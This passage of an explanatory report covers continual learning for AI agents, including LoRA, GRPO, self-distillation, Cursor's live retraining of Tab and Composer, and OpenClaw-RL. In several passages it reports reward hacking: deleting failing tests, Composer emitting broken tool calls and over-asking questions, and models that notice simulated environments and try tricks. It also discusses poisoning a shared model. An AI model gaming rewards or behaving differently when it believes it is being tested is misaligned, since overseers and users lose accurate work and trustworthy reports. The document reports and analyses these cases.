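# AI agents that keep fine-tuning themselves after deployment, compared with one centrally trained frontier model

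## How a deployed agent can learn, and who holds the model

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on narrower data. Developers of large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, fine-tune them before release and then stop. An AI agent that kept fine-tuning itself would continue to change its own model after release, as it worked. Researchers treat this as a case of continual learning, the problem of teaching a system new things one after another without losing the old ones. If many agents each fine-tuned themselves on their own work, they would soon be running many different models, whereas today the users of a product mostly share one.

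A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model responds to a text. The context is the text the model gets when it answers, including the instructions, the conversation so far and any files or notes the surrounding software has put there. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights, and the base model is the checkpoint from which later updates start. An agent is a model that runs in a loop. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 recent papers, counts a model as an agent when it has tools, memory and a stopping rule, but not when someone calls it only once. Frontier models are the most capable general models, which a few large developers train centrally.

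### The ordinary case

A coding agent might work every day on the same repository, a company's shared store of program code. The model's developer trained and tested its weights, then froze them before deployment. On Monday the agent runs the project's tests and they all fail. It finds that the tests need a local database, which has to be started by hand. For the rest of the session it starts the database every time, because what it found is still in its context. This is called in-context learning, in which the agent's behaviour improves but its weights don't change. On Tuesday a new session begins with an empty context, so the agent doesn't know to start the database and the tests fail again.

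The usual remedy is to record information as text that the model can read later. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* lists the forms this takes. Coding agents load instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, at the start of every session. Chat products condense past conversations into a profile of the user. Other software searches an outside store and adds what looks relevant to the model's context. When a long session fills the context, the model compresses hours of work into a summary of a few thousand tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and continues from that summary. So on Tuesday the agent may well find an instruction to start the database first. But its weights have not changed, so the discovery is lost if someone deletes the file.

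### Three arrangements

If Monday's discovery is to go into the weights, someone has to decide whose weights.

Under central release, the norm today, a developer trains one model, tests it and serves it unchanged until the next version. A user's session can affect the weights only if the developer collects it and trains the next version on it, perhaps months later, and the developer has little reason to do that for one company's database. Release can take months even after a model is ready. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, points out in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026) that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February but released it to the public only in June. The advantage of central release is that every user gets the same checkpoint, so testers need to examine only one.

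A shared continual model also serves everyone, but the developer retrains it often on data from its use. The general part of Monday's lesson, to check for a missing service before rewriting code that fails its tests, could reach every user within days. The specific part, the name and setup of one company's database, is useless to other users and might expose private information. Bad data can also reach every user, and Patel asks how a developer would stop users from planting hidden instructions or "some kind of malicious inclination" in a model that learns from all of them.

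Separate continual models start from the same base, and each agent, user or organisation then gets its own updates. The company's agent learns the database, the naming habits and the reviewers' preferences, but an agent at another company gains nothing from this. After a few months the two agents run different models, and a test result for one is weak evidence about the other. Separate models also cost more to serve, because a provider saves a great deal of computing by answering thousands of requests at once with the same weights. A provider might update separate versions and later merge them into a common model, though Patel concedes that the merging may be technically harder than the updating.

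With central release and with a shared continual model, the developer normally keeps the weights on its own servers. With separate models, either the provider stores a small set of changes for each customer, or an organisation downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, and trains it on its own machines. Google's Vertex AI platform already lets customers tune Gemini models in the first way, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, although the customer has to start each round of training. The choice matters most when a customer wants to switch providers. Today Patel can start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it in Claude Code. Once a provider holds a model that has spent months learning about one organisation, he argues, switching is like dismissing an experienced employee and training a new one from nothing, and the provider can charge accordingly.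 An organisation that holds its own weights avoids that charge, but what its model has learned is tied to a base model that will become outdated.

### Changing the weights cheaply

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps. For each example, the training program computes a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the desired one. It then works out which way to change each weight to lower the loss. These directions make up the gradient, and a gradient step moves every weight slightly in its direction.

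Updating every weight of a large model for each user would mean storing a full copy of the model for each user. The common way round this is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the base model alone and trains a small addition called an adapter. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices, and for one such matrix W the adapter gives

W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The product BA has the same shape as W, but its rank is at most r. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it can move an output. With r = 1, the adapter computes one number from the input and adds one fixed pattern to the output, scaled by that number. With r = 16, it computes sixteen numbers, each scaling its own pattern. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 16 holds 131,072 numbers, under one per cent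 of the 16.8 million in W.

The base model stays intact, so removing the adapter restores it exactly. But an adapter can still cause forgetting while it is on, because the model then computes with W', which can be worse than W at something the adapter's training data never touched. A small adapter is also limited in how much it can change the model. Transformer compares it to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work well for amending recipes but badly for turning the book into a motorcycle manual.

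How often the weights change is separate from how many of them change. A provider may collect a day's sessions and train on them overnight, or the weights may change while the agent is working. The second approach is test-time training, which Chen and colleagues define as updating the weights during deployment, on the current query or session, with no separate phase of curated training beforehand.

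### What the update learns from

Every method needs something to tell it which way is better, and for a deployed agent this is usually the scarcest ingredient.

The simplest training signal is a good example to imitate. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of a text, such as a session that ended well or the code that a senior engineer wrote to replace the agent's attempt. Someone has to supply or choose the example. The model also learns to copy any mistakes in it, such as spending half an hour searching the wrong file for a bug.

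Reinforcement learning needs only a score. The agent attempts a task, something grades the attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A widely used version is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which runs several attempts at the same task and compares each with the group. Suppose that the coding agent tries to fix a bug four times and the test suite passes the first and the last attempt, so that the scores are 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5. The advantage of each attempt is its reward minus the group mean:

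1 − 0.5 = +0.5  
0 − 0.5 = −0.5  
0 − 0.5 = −0.5  
1 − 0.5 = +0.5

Training then makes the tokens of the first and fourth attempts more probable and those of the second and third less probable. (The standard form also divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.5, which turns the values into +1 and −1.) If all four attempts pass, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. In real use, a user asks for a bug fix once, so the group contains only one attempt. Its mean equals its only score, and the advantage is always zero. To use GRPO on live work, someone must either rerun the task from the same starting point or find a different baseline to compare against. The score is also open to reward hacking, because an agent can get full marks by deleting the failing tests instead of fixing the bug.

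Self-distillation lets an agent learn from a correction given in words. Suppose the agent tries to run the tests, and the engineer replies that the database has to be up first. With that remark in its context, the model would give a high probability to starting the database, which it would not do otherwise. The training program runs the model with and without the remark over the same text, then adjusts the weights until the version without it gives nearly the same probabilities as the version with it. In effect, this moves the lesson from the context into the weights. It also provides feedback on every token, whereas a reward is often a single number for a whole attempt. But the training signal can be no better than the remark and the model's understanding of it, and the model learns a mistaken correction as easily as a sound one.

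Chen and colleagues conclude that training on a model's own output works where something can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and degrades elsewhere. This is their interpretation of a very young literature (74 per cent of the papers they reviewed date from 2026), not a measurement. Their conclusion implies that a coding agent with a good test suite is close to the best case, and that its success would tell us little about an agent that drafts letters.

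It also matters which model produced the attempts. Data is on-policy when it comes from the same version of the model that is being trained. On-policy attempts show the current model's own mistakes, and correcting them keeps the model close to its current behavior. Training on older attempts may correct mistakes the model no longer makes. If the coding agent's weights change every night, Monday's transcripts are slightly off-policy by Tuesday, and any scheme with frequent updates has to discard old data or correct for its age. With separate models, each agent's data also becomes off-policy for every other agent once their weights have diverged.

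### Why a new lesson can damage an old skill

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on something new. Researchers first saw it in toy networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer describes it as no less inevitable in modern language models. The cause lies in the gradient step itself. Write g_new for the gradient of the loss on today's example, and g_old for the gradient of the loss on some unrelated skill, such as writing database queries. A step of size η that lowers the new loss changes the old one by approximately

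−η (g_old · g_new)

The dot product in brackets is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, which improves the old skill too, and negative when they point in opposing directions, which raises the old loss. The product is rarely exactly zero because each weight contributes to many skills. Today's example contains no information about database queries, so the training program can't take them into account.

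One small training step rarely does visible harm, though a large one can. The greater danger is thousands of steps on narrow data, with nothing to pull the weights back. An agent that spends six months in a single Python repository could get worse at Java without anyone noticing, because no Java task comes up. The oldest remedy is to mix earlier examples into the new training data so that g_old contributes to each step. Developers can therefore update a model by continuing training from a checkpoint with a portion of old data mixed in. Transformer describes this workaround, but goes too far in the same article when it says that developers must retrain a model on everything it already learned in order to update it.

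### How much does it matter?

Patel (June 2025) argued in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* that language models' lack of continual learning is a "huge huge problem". He had spent more than a hundred hours using the models to build small tools for his podcast, which tidied transcripts, picked out clips and helped to write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks, which ought to suit them, and could find no way to make them better over time. They did improve within a session. After he rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model his version, its suggestions for the next one could be good, but that improvement was lost when the session ended. He did not think reinforcement learning was an answer, because his human editors had improved without anyone building a practice environment for each part of their job. He guessed that if AI progress stopped, less than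 a quarter of white-collar employment would go. He put even odds on AI learning on the job as well as a person by 2032.

Patel's best-known argument is an analogy with learning the saxophone. A student tries to play, fails and is sent away, and the next student gets only her written notes. However good the notes become, no student will ever play well. This is persuasive for the saxophone, but it assumes that what an office worker learns resembles a motor skill, when some of it, such as "start the database first", can be written down in a sentence. His programming example is more relevant. Claude Code would undo an optimisation that they had worked out together because the session summary left out the reason for it, though a better summary would have fixed that.

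Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, responded to Patel's words in a Big Technology Podcast interview that premiered on 30 July 2025. He first said that the problem did not have to be solved, because ten million Nobel-level biologists who could never read another textbook would still make a lot of breakthroughs. He also saw no reason why a context could not hold 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. He was vaguer about changing the weights. He mentioned an inner loop of learning within an episode and an outer loop across episodes, and said that reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, before reinforcement learning overcame it. Transformer quotes him as having "some evidence" that continual learning is easier than it seems, but in the transcript he says "maybe some evidence" and does not say what it is.

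Amodei and Patel debated this on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, and their main disagreement was about coding. Amodei said that unfamiliarity with the codebase was not among the top complaints he saw about Claude Code, because the model reads the code into its context and so absorbs at once what a new engineer needs months to learn. Patel answered that coding is unusual because the repository serves as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei granted that in-context learning is a little weaker and shorter-lived than learning on the job. He still thought it might be enough for most purposes, and he saw a "good chance" that a single model would learn on the job within a year or two.

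Patel cited a 2025 study of experienced developers working in repositories they already knew. They felt more productive with AI models, he said, but their output was about 20 per cent lower. Amodei replied that the gains inside Anthropic were unambiguous. The drop in output does not by itself show that missing on-the-job learning was the cause, and Amodei has a commercial interest in the models he was defending. Amodei has the stronger case on the running example, since most of what an agent needs to know about a repository is in the repository or fits in a note. Patel's example of a video editor is harder to answer, because what an editor learns in six months about an audience's taste may never have been written down. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on memory in current models, takes a position near Amodei's and predicts that better notes and longer contexts will become "quite useful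 over 2026 and 2027" with no change to the weights.

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, went further than his chief executive and predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. The wording comes from Transformer, and gu-log's blog post *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026) places the remark on the No Priors podcast. Neither source gives a test for "satisfying", so the prediction is hard to score.

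Continual learning, strictly defined, had not been achieved by the autumn of 2026. Under the definition that Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on the subject, gave in Transformer, a system must gather its own training data from new experience, work out what problem it faces, and absorb the result without overwriting old memories. Patel's essay of August 2026 still discusses what will change "once we have continual learning". Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, an opinion column from the same year, describes released models as static and expects laboratories to release models that keep learning at some later point. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) also reports that the reasoning models companies use do not learn continuously, but the article is a profile of a start-up that sells a remedy.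 These sources are weak evidence that nobody has solved the problem. Still, no major laboratory appears to have announced a solution, and it is hard to see why one would keep quiet about it.

Under a loose definition, continual learning had partly arrived, because the code editor company Cursor was already retraining a shared model on its users' sessions several times a day. In an earlier essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel had forecast that laboratories would soon release something they called continual learning, that it would be real progress, and that reaching human level might take another five to ten years.

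### What to ask of each system

Particular systems differ in at least four ways, so "solved" is too blunt a word for judging them. The learning signal can come from a test suite, a user's correction, another model's evaluation or the agent's own. The update can change a file of notes, an adapter or all the weights. Updates can come after every task, every night or every few months, and shorter intervals leave less time to catch a bad update. The result can be shared with one user, one company or everyone.

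The last question is who tests the model. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote at a research conference on lifelong learning, warns that many methods for evaluating and aligning models assume a single static base model. Patel would replace the single large check before release with monthly or quarterly inspections. That is feasible for a developer with one shared model, which can also rerun its own tests before each update. Testing ten thousand separate models as carefully would take ten thousand test runs per round of updates, and a customer who trains on its own machines may not run any.

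## One shared model retrained every few hours: Cursor's Tab and Composer

Cursor, which makes a code editor of the same name, has two shared continual models of its own, which it has repeatedly retrained on what customers did with them. Tab is a small, fast model that suggests the developer's next change to the code. Composer is a much larger model that runs Cursor's coding agent.

### Tab: when to suggest and when to stay silent

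Tab runs every time a developer types a character or moves the cursor. It predicts the developer's next action, and the editor displays the prediction if the model's confidence is high enough. The developer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025) reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day.

Often the code so far doesn't settle what comes next, so no model could make the right suggestion. Tab should then show nothing, because a wrong suggestion distracts the developer. In 2022 GitHub Copilot, a competing product, handled this with a separate filter that computed a score from eleven features, such as the programming language and whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score fell below 15 per cent. Cursor instead used reinforcement learning to try to stop Tab itself from producing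 bad suggestions.

Suppose Cursor wants Tab to make a suggestion only when the developer has at least a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. Jain's example gives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for silence. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is above zero, the reward for silence, exactly when p is above 0.25. A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10 per cent chance loses 0.15. For any other threshold t, the reward would be 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection. Cursor doesn't have to train anything to estimate p, because a model that maximises this reward will make a suggestion when p exceeds the threshold and otherwise stay silent. The reward in actual use also depends on the size of the suggestion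 and on the opportunity to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more there. It seems necessary to account for size, since a model could otherwise collect easy rewards by closing brackets.

To raise the average reward, Cursor uses a policy gradient. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model a policy, written π(a | s, θ), which is the probability of taking action a in situation s when the weights are θ. Here s is the state of the developer's code and a is a particular suggestion, or silence. The gradient of the average reward J is

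∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s, θ) ]

where R is the reward and E is an average over situations and over the actions the model takes in them. The term ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more probable. An accepted suggestion moves the weights in its direction with a strength of 0.75, and a rejected one moves them the opposite way with a strength of 0.25. Silence contributes nothing itself, but the probabilities of all actions must add up to one, so making a bad suggestion less likely makes silence more likely.

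Unlike GRPO, this method can work with a single attempt per live request, because it averages over many different requests. One developer's key press is noisy evidence, so the method needs a very large number of them to find a usable direction for updating the model.

The average also has to be over actions that the current weights would choose. Suppose the old version showed a doubtful suggestion half the time, and after an update the new version shows it one time in twenty. The old records contain ten times too many examples of it, and training on them further would keep correcting a mistake that the model has mostly stopped making. Reweighting the old records can fix the proportions, but it adds noise and can't supply users' responses to suggestions that the old version never made. Cursor therefore releases each new checkpoint to users and waits for fresh responses before taking the next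 training step. In September 2025, one round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. For the same number of requests, developers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and rejected far fewer. Jain doesn't give the old acceptance rate, but if it was 30 per cent, rejections fell by about 30 per cent. These are Cursor's own figures. They fit the reward's main purpose, which was to teach the model when not to make a suggestion, but they are little evidence that Tab got better at writing code.

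### Composer: a new checkpoint every five hours

Composer edits files, runs commands and works through a task over many steps, so a developer's response to it is harder to interpret than a key press. Cursor first trains it in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that such simulations reproduce the computer well but not the person directing the agent. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says on Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell it is in a simulated environment and then tries tricks it would not use in production. In live sessions, both the user and the computer are real.

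In each round of what Cursor calls real-time RL, the editor first records how users respond to the current checkpoint, over billions of tokens of interaction. Cursor's software turns those responses into rewards. The training program then calculates an update to all of the model's weights, which takes more compute than training only an adapter. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check for significant regressions. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint. A round takes about five hours, so Cursor can fit four in a day and the data stays nearly on-policy.

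Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. Agent edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent and latency fell by 10.3 per cent. These are also the company's own numbers, and Jackson and colleagues don't give sample sizes, margins of error or the number of training rounds between the versions. Edit survival is at least a better measure than acceptance, because the developer has had time to read the code and run it. The gains are modest. They would matter a great deal if each week of training added as much again, but the published figures don't show whether that happens or whether the first few rounds produced most of the possible improvement.

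### Two ways of gaming the reward

Composer reads files and runs terminal commands through tool calls, short structured requests that the editor carries out. At first Cursor discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. A discarded example contributes nothing to the policy gradient, just as if its reward were zero. On tasks where Composer would probably fail, a real attempt had a negative expected reward, which is worse than zero, so training made Composer more likely to emit broken calls on those tasks. Cursor had accidentally given broken calls the same zero reward that it deliberately gave Tab for doing nothing. It fixed the problem by counting broken tool calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they noticed the problem.

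In the other, subtler case, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, so it couldn't simply penalise questions. But because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became a bad choice, however often Composer did it, and without a change the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor's staff noticed the fall while monitoring the model and changed the reward function until the share stabilised.

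Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every stage between the user's action and the reward can contain a flaw. But they claim that hacks are also harder to get away with, because users trying to get work done will object, whereas in a simulation a model that cheats just gets a higher score. They argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

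In both cases the reward did not capture what users wanted and engineers had to repair it, which casts doubt on that argument's premise. There is also no sign that complaints alerted engineers to the problem with clarifying questions, since a developer who gets a needless question will usually just answer it. The problem showed up in a chart of how often Composer edited code, which engineers can also track in simulated training.

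Still, the claim is partly right. A live system has outside measures that a fixed set of test tasks lacks, such as whether the code is still there later. By contrast, in one type of simulated task used to train Composer 2.5, the model had to rebuild a feature that had been removed from a codebase, and tests scored the result. Pulse 2.0's *Cursor* reports that new forms of reward hacking appeared as the model improved, including one that involved reverse engineering. No customer was waiting for the feature, so only the engineers could have objected.

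Real users are likely to stop a hack that causes a problem they can see within the hour. They are much less likely to stop one that pleases them, such as a confident summary of work the agent only half finished, or code that runs today but has a security hole. Training on their reactions could even encourage such hacks. When users do catch a hack, it is in their own work, after the checkpoint has passed its tests and gone out to everyone.

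### What the loop needs

Few companies could copy this approach. User responses are noisy, and Cursor can learn from them only because it has so many. Jackson and colleagues stress that training needs large batches to make progress, even with on-policy data. Cassano says the hardware also sits idle for long stretches, because each step has to wait until users have responded to the latest checkpoint.

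In simulated training, one group of machines runs practice sessions while another updates the weights, so neither has to wait. Some sessions therefore come from slightly outdated weights, which Cursor accepts. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that supplied much of the infrastructure, estimates that this loses a few per cent in learning, but that keeping every machine busy more than makes up for the loss. A simulation can also run 16 or 128 attempts at the same task and compare them, as GRPO requires. A bad attempt wastes some computing time, but no customer sees it.

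The model also has to be good before live training can begin, because people won't use a bad one and so won't provide feedback. Cassano calls this the paradox of the method. Composer first learns to reason and call tools in simulation, and live training then improves those skills. Dzhulgakov calls the live stage a "cherry on top". So even the best-documented shared continual model in commercial use gets most of its ability from ordinary training before release.

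Composer 2's weights take up about a terabyte, and simulated training produces a new version every five to fifteen minutes, which has to be sent to clusters on other continents. Cursor and Fireworks found that a single training step leaves many of the weights unchanged, so they send only the differences, which can be about twenty times smaller than the full model. The transfer usually takes less than a minute, and the receiving servers pause for perhaps 30 seconds to swap the weights. Cursor uses the same system for its live updates.

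The five-hour round also depends on short tasks. In March 2026 users usually reacted within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. Cursor expects agents to work alone for longer and return to the user only every few hours. It would then get fewer responses, but better ones, because users would be judging finished work. Cassano says the team is shortening the cycle for now, while it finds stable settings, and will have to lengthen it again later. If agents keep taking on longer tasks, it will be harder to collect enough feedback for frequent updates.

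These requirements are even harder to meet with separate models. Jackson and colleagues wrote that Cursor was "exploring ways to tailor Composer to specific organizations", and live training suits that in principle, because the data already comes from the people the model is meant to serve. But a single company produces far less data. Suppose a company has 50 developers who each receive 40 agent edits a day, or 2,000 in all, and 80 per cent of those edits survive. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, detecting an improvement of the size Cursor reported would take about 7,500 edits with each version, or more than a week of the whole company's work. Cursor has enough traffic to do it within a few hours. A company's own version would need a more informative signal than whether edits survive, or much slower updates.

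Cursor may never have released such a version. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) covers the product's relaunch at the end of November. The changes it lists include a faster interface and shared projects, but no models for individual organisations.

### Composer 2.5 against the frontier

Cursor can update all of Composer's weights only because it holds them. Composer 2 and its successor from later that spring, Composer 2.5, both start from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Cassano said Cursor started from a published model, rather than first training its own base model, to get a useful product to users sooner.

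Figures in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, from the newsletter The Batch, show that the results were close to those of the best models of the time. For the Coding Agent Index, Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ran each model in its maker's own software.

| | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding Agent Index, strongest settings | 63 | 67 | 65 |
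| CursorBench, strongest settings | 63.2% | 64.8% | 64.3% |
| CursorBench, default settings | 63.2% | 61.6% | 59.2% |

The gap in price was much larger than the gap in score. A task on the index cost an average of $0.44 with Composer 2.5 in its fast mode and $4.14 with Opus 4.7 at maximum reasoning, more than nine times as much. Composer took 6.7 minutes per task, compared with 17.7 for Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting. Cassano attributes the low price to specialisation. He argues that a model has limited capacity, and that Cursor can devote all of it to software engineering inside one product.

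None of this measures what live training contributed. The improvements Cursor listed for Composer 2.5 came from simulated training, which used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. One was a form of self-distillation that used a hint about better tools to correct the model after a bad tool call. Cursor introduced it because it's hard to tell which step went wrong from a single reward at the end of a session of several hundred thousand tokens. The scores therefore support building a specialised model on an open base, but they don't show that retraining it every few hours beats retraining it every few months.

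Composer's standing at the end of 2026 is unclear. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August, after the two companies had launched a joint model, Grok 4.5, according to Business Standard's *Elon Musk's SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of AI startup Cursor*. Grok 4.6 followed, and on 30 November Cursor itself became Grok Build. Composer, a specialised model, had narrowly trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring, but it would have needed large gains to stay as close to the newer GPT-6 family.

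### Dependence on a supplier

Cursor also sells access to other companies' models, whose weights it doesn't hold. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would end the contract under which Cursor's customers used its models. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed 12 November as the last day and ruled out supplying any future models in the meantime. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to keep to its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI under Elon Musk, and because Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had used OpenAI's models to train its own. OpenAI had no complaint about Cursor's own conduct.

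Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, replied that OpenAI's models served about 5 per cent of user traffic. He said Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure for our business", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). Truell had reason to play down the loss, but the damage did look containable, partly because the notice gave OpenAI no power over Composer's weights. Anthropic also promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports. Developers could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts for chat and agent work, though not for automatic model selection or cloud agents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026).

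The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended access temporarily on 12 November, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that brought the GPT-6 models, including the more capable Astra, to the renamed product. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) mentions stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, but no financial terms. The protections on outputs affect live training, because a company that retrains its own model on customers' sessions needs to exclude any competitor's output in them if its contract forbids training on it.

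A customer who fine-tunes a closed model depends on its supplier even more. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), OpenAI scheduled GPT-5 and o3 for shutdown on 11 December 2026, with six months' notice, and fine-tuned versions were to stop working the same day. The customer keeps the training data but has to repeat the fine-tuning and testing on a new model.

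Moonshot can't switch off Composer in that way, because Cursor has its own copy of the weights. But Moonshot could stop publishing better ones, which would leave Composer with an ageing base. Cursor had begun to deal with that risk by June 2026, when it announced a model of its own. *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor掏出新模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, reports that the model has more than 1.5 trillion parameters and was pretrained on over 100,000 GPUs. Few companies have the hardware to train at that scale. Cursor got access to it through SpaceX, whose purchase of Cursor prompted OpenAI's notice.

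## Personal agents trained by their own conversations: OpenClaw-RL and MetaClaw

A person might react to their assistant only a few dozen times a day, so a model trained on those reactions alone has to learn much more from each one than Cursor's model does. In March 2026, two research groups released systems that try to do this. Both work with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs commands, edits files and exchanges messages with its user over more than 20 channels.

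An agent's action always gets some response, such as a user's reply, a command's output or a passing test. Agents already read this response to decide what to do next. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses it as training data. Wang and colleagues published the method in March and revised it substantially in May.

### Four processes that don't wait for each other

The system has four parts. The serving program holds the current weights and answers requests. The environment is wherever the agent acts, which for a personal assistant is the user's own computer. A judge, another language model, grades each of the agent's answers based on the answer and whatever came next. The trainer collects the graded answers and uses them to update the weights.

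Reinforcement learning software often gathers a batch of attempts, grades them, trains on them and only then gathers more. An assistant that worked this way would keep its user waiting during grading and training. OpenClaw-RL runs these steps at the same time. The server can work on a user's fifth message while the judge uses that message to grade the fourth answer and the trainer works through earlier answers. The judge can't grade an answer until the next message arrives, and the trainer doesn't start until it has 16 samples, but neither delay holds up the conversation. When an update is ready, the trainer passes the new weights to the server.

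OpenClaw also sends the model housekeeping requests, such as requests to organise its memory. The server answers these but leaves them out of the training data.

### One remark, two signals

Suppose a user asks an agent to change the port number in a settings file, and the agent replies with a new version of the whole file without reading the old one. The user answers, "you should have checked the file first".

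The judge first turns this into a grade, which is +1 if the answer did what the user wanted, −1 if it didn't and 0 if the reaction is unclear. Its instructions count any request to redo or change something as a −1, and thanks or a move to the next task as a +1. The system asks the judge several times and takes the majority, so votes of −1, −1 and 0 give −1, and training then makes the agent's answer less probable. GRPO compares several attempts at the same request, but here there is only one, so Wang and colleagues use the grade itself as the advantage, much as Cursor does with Tab's rewards.

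A grade of −1 doesn't show what was wrong, so the system also uses a form of self-distillation, which the paper calls on-policy distillation. If the user's reply contains a usable correction, the judge rewrites it as a hint of one to three sentences, such as "Read the existing file before proposing changes to it." It doesn't pass on the raw reply, because people often mix a correction with an unrelated new question. The system adds the hint to the user's original request. A teacher model, which in the March version is the agent's own model run a second time, then calculates how probable each token of the original answer would have been given the hint, rather than writing a new answer.

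Say that the agent gave its first token a probability of 0.60 for "Here" (as in "Here is the new file") and 0.20 for "Let" (as in "Let me read the file"). With the hint, the teacher gives 0.15 and 0.70. The differences in log-probability are

log 0.15 − log 0.60 = −1.39 for "Here"  
log 0.70 − log 0.20 = +1.25 for "Let"

so training should make "Here" less likely and "Let" more likely. The March version looked only at tokens that the agent had actually written. It could lower "Here", but "Let" would gain only indirectly. The revised version compares probabilities for the agent's four likeliest tokens at every position, so it can raise "Let" directly.

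Both versions score each token given the preceding text of the original answer. Once that answer has begun "Here is the new file", the teacher is predicting the rest of a reply that doesn't follow the hint, so its later probabilities are of little use. Most of the training signal therefore comes from the few points where the answer could still have gone another way.

The training program adds the two signals together:

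L = w_RL · L_grade + w_OPD · L_hint

L_grade is the reinforcement learning loss with the vote as its advantage, L_hint is the distillation loss, and both weights w are 1. If the judge finds no usable correction, L_hint is zero and only L_grade contributes to the loss. Simple approval or annoyance therefore still affects training, though less than an explicit correction does.

Some feedback also applies only in certain situations. For example, "check the file first" is useful advice when the agent is changing an existing file, but not when it is creating a new one. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) treats this as the central difficulty of learning from users, since one reply may imply several changes that apply under different conditions, or may give no reliable basis for a lasting change. In OpenClaw-RL, whether the model learns when a correction applies depends on how the judge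 words the hint and how the model generalises from it.

### Choosing the hint and limiting its force

A clumsy hint can make the teacher's predictions differ so much from the agent's that training on the difference becomes unstable. In the March version, the judge wrote several hints and the system picked the longest, on the theory that it held the most information. In the revised version, the judge writes three hints. For each hint, the system counts how many of the agent's four most probable tokens at each position in the answer are also among the teacher's four most probable. If the agent's four are "Here", "Let", "Sure" and "I", and the teacher's are "Let", "I", "First" and "Here", the count is three. The system adds up the counts over the whole answer and keeps the hint with the highest total.

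This rule protects against drastic corrections, but its weakness is that it also favours minor ones. A hint that changed nothing would get a perfect overlap, and only the judge's earlier decision that the reply contains something useful keeps such hints out.

The other safeguard is a clip, a limit on how large a difference in log-probability may count. For a candidate token v, the revised method computes the advantage

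A_v = q_v · clip(log p_T(v) − log p(v), −C, C)

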